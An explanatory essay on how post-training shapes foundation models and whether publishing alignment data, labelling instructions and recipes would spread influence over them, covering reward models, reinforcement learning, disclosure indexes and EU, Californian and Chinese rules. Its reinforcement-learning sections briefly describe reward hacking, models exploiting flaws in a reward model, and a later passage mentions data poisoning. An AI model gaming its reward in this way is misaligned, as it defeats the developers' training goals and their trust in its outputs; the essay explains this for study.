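# Open alignment data, labelling instructions and training recipes, and who gains influence over foundation models

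## What are alignment data, labelling instructions and training recipes?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base for many different products. The best known are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers begin with pretraining, in which software feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. A pretrained model can continue any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Post-training is all the training after that, and it makes the model follow instructions, behave in chosen ways and carry out tasks.

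Post-training shapes much of what users notice about a model, including when it refuses a request and how it handles a medical or political question. Alignment data are the examples, comparisons and graded tasks that developers use in post-training to shape this behaviour. Labelling instructions are the written rules that people or models use to judge answers. A training recipe sets out the order of the training stages and the data mixture, methods, settings and code for each. Some developers also publish a behaviour document, such as a constitution or a model specification, that describes how the model should behave. Developers keep most of the other material secret, so a few companies decide the behaviour of widely used models. Some people want developers to publish this material so that more people share that influence. This proposal is easy to confuse with the more familiar one of releasing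 the weights.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation for six model families, argues that the choice of objectives and data determines what a model ends up aligned to far more than the optimisation algorithm does. The survey does not test this directly, but the mechanics of post-training make it plausible.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a good reply. Software joins the two into one text, with markers that separate the developer's background instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply. The model then learns to predict the next word, as before. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training, that developers usually leave the prompt out of the error calculation. Only mistakes in the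 reply change the weights, so the model learns to write replies rather than prompts.

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, developers could produce a leading model with about 10,000 good examples written by people. They now use about a million prompts or more, and other language models write most of the replies. Training one model on the outputs or judgments of another is called distillation. The volume of text has grown faster than the number of prompts, because models that reason at length need long examples. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, at about 300 million tokens (word fragments), and the reasoning set of Olmo 3, an open model released a year later, at about 20 billion.

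### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a labeller judged better. Comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, which is slow, and many requests have no single right answer.

In an invented example, a tenant writes that the landlord wants them out in two weeks and asks whether that is legal. Answer A is that two weeks is probably too short, followed by an explanation of what a valid notice normally contains and how to reply in writing. Answer B is a brief note that the rules vary from place to place, with a suggestion to call a local advice service. The labelling instructions are to choose the answer that does most to solve the user's problem, so the labeller picks A.

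That label is only relative. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful even when every answer is wrong. Lambert also stresses that preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a closely related model. Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, and comparing two answers that a model would never produce does little to correct it.

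The next step is to turn such choices into a number. A reward model is a language model with its final layer altered so that it puts out a single score for an answer. Developers usually train it on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

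The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is about 82 percent. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5, because only the difference matters.

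Training compares the prediction with the label. The error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the labeller chose, here −ln(0.82), or about 0.20. This small error leads to a small correction that moves A's score up a little and B's down. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to roughly track the labellers' choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Any two of them agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time, which limits how consistent a reward model trained on their judgments can be.

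### How the instructions set the direction of training

With one line of the labelling instructions changed, the same labeller picks B from the same two answers. Under the new line, the better answer to a legal or medical question makes no claim about the user's own case and refers them to a professional.

The reward model had given B only an 18 percent chance of being preferred, so the loss rises from 0.20 to 1.70. The correction now raises B's score and lowers A's, and it is about four and a half times as large. The tenant, the answers and the algorithm are the same as before. After a few thousand labels of this kind, the reward model will score cautious referrals highly on questions that no labeller saw, and the assistant trained against it will start sending people to advice services.

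Gaps in the instructions also affect the training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some labellers, comparing replies to messages about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The instructions had not covered this, so the labellers relied on their own assumptions, which became part of the training data. Fixing such a gap, or changing the policy later, often means relabelling or collecting new data.

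Labelling instructions also have to rank conflicting goals. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first while collecting training data, then told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

### Reinforcement learning, tasks and graders

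With a reward model in hand, developers can train the assistant by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process finds answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

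r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the model after supervised fine-tuning. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to the fine-tuned model.

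Some requests need no reward model because a program can check the result. This allows for reinforcement learning tasks, which are exercises that a model can attempt many times. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) divides a task into a world, an intent, a set of tools and a grader. For example, a task might be to fix a calendar program that shows 29 February 2028 as 1 March. The world is a frozen copy of the program with everything it needs to run. The intent is a bug report asking for a fix, and the tools are a file editor and a command line. The grader is a set of tests that pass only when leap-year dates are correct. After each attempt, the software discards the changes and restores the frozen copy. Such tasks are difficult and expensive to make in quantity, and few ready-made ones exist.

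The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model could learn from simple graders. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for correct formatting. The algorithm then scored each answer against its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if formatting is ignored, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Task designers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

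No program can check the reply to the tenant, but another language model can grade replies of that sort using written rules. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user's morals". A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true of a reply, and a weighted sum of these estimates went directly into the reward. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human safety labels. Tuning the grader's prompts took only 518 hand-labelled replies. However, the quality of the grader mattered a great deal. Average accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44 percent for the smallest model tested to 94 percent for the largest.

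For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped reward models that give a single score. Instead, the model in training grades answers itself using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations. The rubrics serve the same purpose as labelling instructions for human contractors, so a developer using this method could publish all its human comparisons and still withhold much of what shapes its model's behaviour.

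### How recipes changed between 2022 and 2026

InstructGPT set the three-stage pattern that most developers followed at first. It used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, then a reward model trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. This small amount of data was enough for labellers to prefer the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

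Later recipes added stages and used much more data. In the chapter on recipes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert takes Tülu 3 as the fully open example of this period. Its developers, including Lambert, used about a million examples for fine-tuning, then about a million on-policy preference pairs, and finally a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Developers have since applied the recipe to several base models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM, which is some evidence that a published recipe can transfer between models.

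With DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning moved to the centre. DeepSeek first ran an experiment, R1-Zero, that skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a base model on checkable problems alone. Accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its writing was weak. The full R1 recipe dealt with this in four steps:

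1. Fine-tune the base model on a small set of readable reasoning examples.
2. Run large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Sample many answers from the result, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on about 800,000 of them, roughly a quarter on general topics.
4. Run reinforcement learning again, now mixing checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

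Preferences had come to play only a small part, at the end of training. The last step ran for 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 because longer exposure risked reward hacking. The helpfulness judgments came from the company's earlier model, V3, rather than from people. V3 compared the answers in each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which the gap was clear.

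In 2026 several developers divided training among specialist models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a general round of fine-tuning, followed by separate reinforcement learning for a set of "teacher" models, each in one field such as coding, web search, mathematics or safety. A final stage combines their skills in one "student" model. The student generates its own answers, and at every token the training software adjusts the student's probabilities to bring them closer to those of the relevant teacher. Earlier methods, which averaged the specialists' weights or trained a single model on all the fields at once, often improved one skill at the expense of another.

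Xiaomi's engineers claim that the merged model, or student, keeps the peak performance of its best teacher in every field. Their figures are mostly consistent with this. On a test of repairing real software, the student scored 73.4 percent, close to its teacher's 74.2. But on a test of difficult web searches it scored 45.4 against 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. A follow-up paper, *MOPD* (2026), compared the method with four alternatives on a smaller model and found that it beat the next best by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. It also found that training was stable only when the teachers shared an origin with the student, which matters for anyone hoping to combine specialist models published by different organisations.

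DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each merge more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 merges nine, though Lambert notes that developers are far from unanimous about the approach. Computing has also shifted from pretraining to post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67 percent of their computing in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

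### What a developer can release

"Open" can refer to any of these materials. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, sorts the components of a model into datasets, code and weights, and lists fine-tuning and preference datasets separately from pretraining text. It doesn't list labelling instructions separately, but it should, because an outsider can do different things with each component.

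| Release | What an outsider can do with it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, study it, alter it with further training | The material that produced its behaviour |
| Alignment data | Read the examples and judgments, remove or relabel some, train a different base model on them | The rules behind the labels, and comparisons of the new model's own answers |
| Labelling instructions and rubrics | See what the developer asked labellers or graders to reward, criticise it, collect new labels under the same or different rules | Evidence that labellers followed the rules, or that the finished model does |
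| Written recipe | Repeat the stages and settings with other data | The data, and details that the description leaves out |
| Code | Run the procedure without rebuilding the software, and check how it really works | The data and the computing power |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its training data is undisclosed. *DeepSeek-R1* came with downloadable weights and an unusually detailed account of the training recipe. The account says that the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, but readers would need the pairs themselves to see which answers were preferred. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a grading scheme for releases, places weights with light documentation in its lowest class. People can modify and build on a model released this way, but they can't reproduce it or confirm all of its producer's claims. A fully open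 model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe.

The materials also differ in how well they transfer between models. Example answers for supervised fine-tuning can be used with almost any base model, but preference pairs become somewhat less useful with an unrelated model because they are no longer on-policy. A group with its own model may therefore benefit more from published prompts and labelling instructions, which let it generate new answers and have them judged, than from the old judgments. Chalkidis treats publishing the data as an optional last step, which companies may skip because the data gives them a competitive edge. Developers that want to publish human judgments may also be unable to, since according to Lambert the data suppliers' standard contracts often forbid it.

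## Why might publishing this material spread influence over models?

Anthropic, which collects alignment data, made an early and unusually full argument for publishing it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Most of the paper describes how the company trained an assistant on human comparisons. Anthropic deliberately avoided defining good behaviour. It paid online workers to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and mostly let them interpret those words themselves.

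This was enough to find out whether the method worked. But Bai and colleagues thought that researchers shouldn't decide alone how an assistant in public use ought to behave, and they discussed this in a short section near the end of the paper, "Alignment Data as a Public Good".

### Alignment data as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A file of comparisons meets the first condition because copying it costs almost nothing, and it fails the second only because its owner keeps it secret.

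Bai and colleagues complained that private companies decide opaquely what alignment data should reward, and that the governance of these decisions gives power to people with a financial interest. Outsiders had struggled to offer an alternative, partly because it was unclear what form the data should take. By 2022 several research groups were using similar methods, and ranked comparisons seemed to scale better than many other techniques. With a common format, people without a laboratory could begin to gather useful data.

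The paper suggests that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a very high-quality set of comparisons. A new governance structure would give a wider range of people a say in how the organisation made and curated the data. Developers could train and test models on the data, which might in time set standards for behaviour. Bai and colleagues called this "just one speculative possibility" and left open hard questions such as who would pay, who would choose the members, and why a company would train on judgments it hadn't commissioned.

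They also wanted developers to share their existing data. Their main concern was that safety research would stall if each organisation kept its knowledge to itself. A company might object that its data came from users and was therefore private, so they proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the harmlessness ones later. According to the paper, there is no apparent way for such data to do harm, although its next section notes that a developer could reverse the objective and train a harmful model.

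The labelling instructions matter as much as the labels. Workers on Anthropic's harmlessness task tried to provoke bad replies, and Anthropic told them to pick the *more* harmful of two replies. Anyone who had only their raw choices, without that instruction, would mistake the more harmful reply for the less harmful one.

A French government service now does part of what the independent body would do. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better conversation. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate support it. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, mostly in French. The team publishes the data under an open licence, after dropping the roughly 5 percent of conversations in which a filter detects personal information.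 The service is independent of the model developers, but visitors vote for what they like, so the data records their tastes rather than a considered view of how a model should behave.

### Three kinds of influence

Publishing this material could spread influence over how a particular model behaves, who can build a model, or what the field treats as standard. A gain in one kind of influence may bring little of the others.

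Influence over a model's behaviour means having a say in, for example, how ChatGPT answers a question about abortion. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who decides such things, he replied, "Ultimately, the person who can overrule these decisions is me." Published labelling instructions would give outsiders something specific to object to, but Altman could still overrule their objections. A person who downloads an open-weight model can change their own copy, but not the version that everyone else uses.

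Influence over building is the ability to make one's own model. Published data and recipes help with this most directly, because a new developer doesn't have to collect the data or rediscover the recipes.

Influence over standards is less visible. If hundreds of groups train on one dataset, or customers compare products with one test, the people who wrote that dataset or test affect models they have never seen. The independent body that Bai and colleagues proposed would mostly have had this kind of influence, since it would not have built models itself.

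In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues found that people use the term to mean spreading AI's use, its development, its profits or its governance. The first three are about access, and only governance gives the affected people a say in decisions. Access and governance can conflict, because a public with power over AI might vote to restrict access. For example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defending the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an alternative to control by a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues observe that he was not addressing who should make such a decision, or how. Similarly, a company that publishes its comparisons lets others build with them, but gives nobody a say in what the next batch will reward.

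Supporters of openness often want many people to help write the rules for models and also want different models to follow different rules, but it's not obvious that they can have both. If an independent body succeeded in setting a standard, many people might help to write it, but more models would then follow the same rules. If publication instead led to many separate models, each with its own rules, there would be more variety, but most users of any one model would still have no say in its rules.

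### The argument as a chain of premises

For publication to spread influence through new models, four things have to be true.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The material shapes behaviour | Copies of one base model, trained on different data or rules, behave differently across many situations | The copies behave much alike, because pretraining has already fixed most of what matters |
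| Outsiders can use it | Groups with no private help reproduce a behaviour, or change it as they intended, at a cost they can afford | Attempts fail, or succeed only at large companies |
| They use it to build something different | Independent models answer contested questions differently, and the differences trace back to changes in the data | Most groups reuse the material unchanged and get near-copies |
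| People adopt the result | The new models gain lasting use, directly or inside other products | Researchers download the models, but few people rely on them |

The first premise looks the safest. In the tenant example, changing one line in the instructions reversed the label and the direction of training. But Bai and colleagues found that the gender biases of their trained models closely followed those of the underlying language models, which suggests that some traits come mainly from pretraining rather than from alignment data.

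The material that matters has also changed since 2022. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model judges the answers, critical decisions shift from data contributors to the judging model and whoever writes its prompts. DeepSeek-V4's written rubrics are a recent example. If an independent body produced only human comparisons, developers might therefore have less use for them, so it would probably do better to write rubrics as well.

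The second premise can fail for legal reasons even when the data is free to download. The French service may publish the replies of proprietary models and some open-weight ones only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

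Evidence on the third premise is hard to collect, because people who download a dataset rarely report what they did with it. Termignon and colleagues counted 778 people who had requested access to the French data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and surveyed them in October 2025. Only 25 replied, and about eight of those had used the data to train a model. The survey doesn't show whether the data changed how any of these models behaved. The count also leaves out anyone who used the government's own data site, which requires no registration.

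Early signs suggest modest adoption of fully open language models. Tan and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 had about 170,000 monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a similarly sized Llama model from Meta.

People can also influence models without going through these four steps. A journalist who finds a bad rule in a company's labelling instructions may get it changed. A regulator or a large customer could test models against a public dataset. These routes avoid the cost of building a model, but they depend on the company responding to pressure.

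### The benefits that Kapoor and colleagues claim for openness

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe five benefits of openness, with caveats for all but the first. They use "open model" to mean an open-weight model, so their arguments don't automatically apply to alignment data.

The first benefit is that more people can decide what counts as acceptable model behaviour. The developer of a closed model decides this alone. People increasingly get the information they need through models, much as they do through social media platforms, so Kapoor and colleagues think the decision should account for the views of those affected and the setting in which the model is used. The developer of an open model sets its initial behaviour, but anyone building on the model can specify different behaviour.

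Suppose a housing charity downloads a model that refers every tenant to an advice service. With the weights alone, the charity can write new examples and train the model to explain notice periods. If it also had the original comparisons and labelling instructions, it could make a better-informed change by finding the rule that led the model to refer people elsewhere and relabelling only the affected pairs. The comparisons would be of little use without any weights, because the charity would first need a base model.

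The other benefits are more innovation, faster science, greater transparency, and less monoculture and market concentration. In a monoculture, many products depend on the same model and may fail in the same ways. The caveats about science and transparency support releasing data. Researchers can study a model's internal workings from its weights, but they need its training data to check whether it amplifies a bias or had already seen the questions in a test. The weights also don't show who did the labelling or under what conditions.

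The caveats about innovation and competition are harder to overcome through publication. Developers of open models generally don't see the feedback and usage records that closed developers use to improve theirs. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised chips less concentrated. They describe what openness could do and call for research into whether it does, alongside a test of marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people can already do without them.

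### What stays with the large companies

Widder, Whittaker and West give the main opposing case in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which *Nature* later accepted for publication. They examine who holds each of the resources needed to build and run a large AI system, and conclude that even the most open systems do not, on their own, ensure democratic access or meaningful competition.

Computing power is the clearest example. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Someone then has to pay to run the model for its users, usually on machines rented from a large technology company. Tan and colleagues call leading AI models "impure public goods" because they are useful only together with private inputs such as computing power and energy. They compare these models to a free library whose catalogue has grown so large that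 most people can't find a book without hiring a private guide. Alignment data is also expensive. Labelling is poorly paid, often traumatic work, but so much of it is needed that the total cost is high, and a new developer who wants judgments under different rules has to pay for it again.

According to Widder and colleagues, most open development consists of fine-tuning models that a few companies have built from scratch. They compare the results to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Building a model from scratch involves many of what they call editorial decisions, and fine-tuning leaves most of these unchanged. If that is right, publishing post-training material opens up only the last part of the process and leaves the earlier parts closed.

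They also argue that openness can strengthen companies that practise it. Google released its Android phone system as open source in 2007, which attracted developers, whose apps attracted customers. Fifteen years later, the UK's competition authority found that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly. Meta released PyTorch, the software that most academic AI researchers use to build models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2023 that the release had been very valuable because outside developers' work fitted easily into the company's products.

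Something similar could happen with alignment data. If a company's dataset became the usual starting point, outside researchers would find its errors and design methods around its format, and the company could use their work for free. Large companies can also add any public dataset to their private ones, while small developers have only the public data. For this reason, Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that holds language recordings, has refused to release its data without restrictions. It says that many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so giving the data away would help others to colonise them digitally.

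Tan and colleagues add that the gap can widen by itself. People who use a hosted assistant correct it, rephrase their requests, and accept or reject its output. The company that runs the service collects this feedback and can train on it, so its alignment data stays current while a published dataset ages. Even programmers working on open-source projects supply such data when they use a company's coding agent.

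Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Widder and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind about two-thirds of websites. Anyone could read the code, but the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed. A file of a million comparisons is much harder to review than that code.

### How far the objection reaches

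Widder and colleagues call maximal openness necessary but not sufficient for any levelling of the field, and they criticise supposedly open developers for withholding human-feedback data. Their argument therefore counts against the idea that publication alone would redistribute power, but it counts less against the idea that publication would have some narrower benefit.

The best reply is to accept their account of computing power and look at the decisions that go into the data. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk with Kasia Odrozek for the Open Source Initiative, Baack agrees that open projects depend heavily on large companies' tools. He adds that this dependence has kept open and closed systems similar in design, so studying an open one can show where people make the important choices in a closed one. This argument was more convincing when developers used similar human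 comparisons, and it's harder to check now that so much depends on private rubrics and graders.

Odrozek's half of the talk is stronger. She argues that every dataset is a system of governance, because somebody decides what goes in and what counts as good. Publishing a dataset lets people see and challenge those choices, and open projects can try fairer ways of making them. For example, tenants, landlords and housing lawyers could debate what a model should say about eviction, and write rules and comparisons to match, without large computers. Odrozek also allows for objections like Te Hiku's. In the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, the people who provide data choose who may use it and on what terms.

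Using published material still takes computing power to train and run a model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that reusing and fine-tuning existing systems can reduce the effects of unequal access to computing. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund post-training, data and the running of models as well as pretraining. Their best example is the non-profit LAION, which used public supercomputers to train a model linking language and sound that now has 14 million downloads a month. But such models are much smaller than leading language models, and Tan and colleagues concede that Europe's publicly funded language models are still unremarkable in quality.

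The reply is therefore a stronger argument about influence over standards and public criticism of existing models than about who can build a model. In 2022 a group could reasonably hope that post-training would be the cheap part of building one. SemiAnalysis estimates that it now takes more than half of the computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a small developer could have the data, the instructions and the full recipe and still not be able to afford the computing to use them.

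## How much do developers publish, and what must they disclose?

Developers publish far more about how their models should behave than about the data and instructions used to make them behave that way. The law has changed this only a little. Rules in the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but developers can comply without releasing any preference comparisons or labelling instructions. China's rules cover labelling instructions, but only regulators have a right to see them.

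### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has compiled since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and the policies around it. A company gets a point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

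Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).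 Reports that the index team compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, partly because companies can disclose unpublished information in their own reports.

But some of the fall is real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, Meta, from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, from 49 to 35. Wan and colleagues also found that companies no longer disclosed some information they had once published. In 2024, Meta earned points for describing its training stages, training objectives and the instructions it gives to people who create data. It lost all of those points in 2025, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 models. The 2025 edition still seemed to be the latest in early December 2026.

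Scores varied widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. At the low end, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that release their models' weights did not consistently score well. IBM and AI21 Labs did, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30.

Wan and colleagues take the spread as a sign that secrecy is mostly a company's choice, which is probably too strong for the leading developers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which want assurances about training data before they build on a model. IBM also put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million, including $2 million for post-training. A company that has spent far more, and whose data is one of its few advantages over close rivals, has more to lose by being open.

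### Disclosure of alignment data

The Index has no separate score for alignment data, but several of its indicators concern closely related information. The data acquisition indicators cover the main sources of new human-made data, the developer's instructions for making it, and the pay, location and protections of the workers. They also cover where synthetic data came from and what it was for. The data properties indicators cover the data's size and make-up, whether anyone outside has access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it. The behaviour policy indicators cover what the model may and may not do, the developer's preferred response style, and whether users can see the default background instructions and the model's intermediate reasoning.

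| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 50% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Anthropic has a perfect score for behaviour policy but discloses only a quarter of the information the Index covers on data acquisition. The gap at xAI is just as wide. A behaviour policy describes what customers can expect but reveals little about how the company produces that behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long behaviour documents, but these describe the companies' aims and don't show what labellers or graders rewarded.

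A company can score well on the Index without releasing any data, because the Index gives points for information. It can usually earn a point by explaining clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. In the 2024 edition, several companies gained points on data labour by stating that they used none. IBM's perfect score therefore doesn't mean that anyone can download the comparisons behind its models.

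Companies give various reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says the information is proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google says that details of its training data could help attackers "poison" the data by planting harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. This worry makes more sense for text Google gathers from the web than for comparisons made by its own contractors.

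### Human preference data

Open human preference data is scarcer than the Index alone suggests. Lambert finds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This includes fully open models, whose developers rely mostly on other models to make the preference judgments.

One reason is cost. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Such a contract typically runs for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week, and the buyer often has to throw out much of the early work because its quality is poor. Suppliers can organise only a limited number of skilled labellers, so they put large or well-known customers first. Many new teams avoid this process by using judgments from language models or a ready-made reward model. Those who do buy human data often can't publish it because of the contract terms described earlier.

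The labelling instructions are also hard to find. Lambert describes them as intricate documents, full of priorities and unusual cases, that the buyer and supplier agree on before work begins. As a public example, he cites the instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT, which are more than four years old and predate ChatGPT, reasoning models and agents.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preference data for language models. HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons to an earlier set of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference covers more tasks and languages. Anyone can train a reward model on these paid human judgments.

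Lambert still doesn't count them as an exception, though he doesn't say exactly what is missing. They have at least two limits for a group that wants to build something different. The comparisons are between answers from particular models, so they are off-policy for an unrelated model. The labellers also followed Nvidia's rules, so a group with different rules, such as the housing charity, would still have to collect new judgments.

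### What the rules cover

Three sets of legal rules and one voluntary standard are relevant to this material. They differ in what they cover and who gets the information.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Post-training data | Labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | The public | A summary of sources, for every stage of training | Not required |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | A high-level summary, including the types of labels | Not required |
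| China's generative AI measures | Regulators, on inspection | Sources, scale and types | Required |
| Open Source AI Definition (voluntary) | The public | A detailed description, but not necessarily the data | A description of the labelling procedures |

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission supplies a template. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

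The duty covers alignment data. The summary has to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). Developers must use the template to describe data from users and data written by models in prose. But they don't have to publish the data itself or the rules used to label it.

This is because the Commission designed the template for other purposes, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* (2025) describes as helping to enforce copyright and data protection law. A newspaper needs a list of sources to find out whether a developer copied its articles, but someone who wants to know why an assistant keeps sending tenants to advice services needs the labelling instructions, which the template doesn't require.

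Open-source developers get only a partial exemption. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), models under an open licence can avoid some of the Act's documentation duties if they meet certain conditions and don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The training summary and copyright duties still apply. According to WilmerHale, someone who modifies an existing model needs to summarise only the content used for the modification. For a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model, that content may be entirely alignment data.

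The Act also requires technical documentation, but this goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The Commission's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

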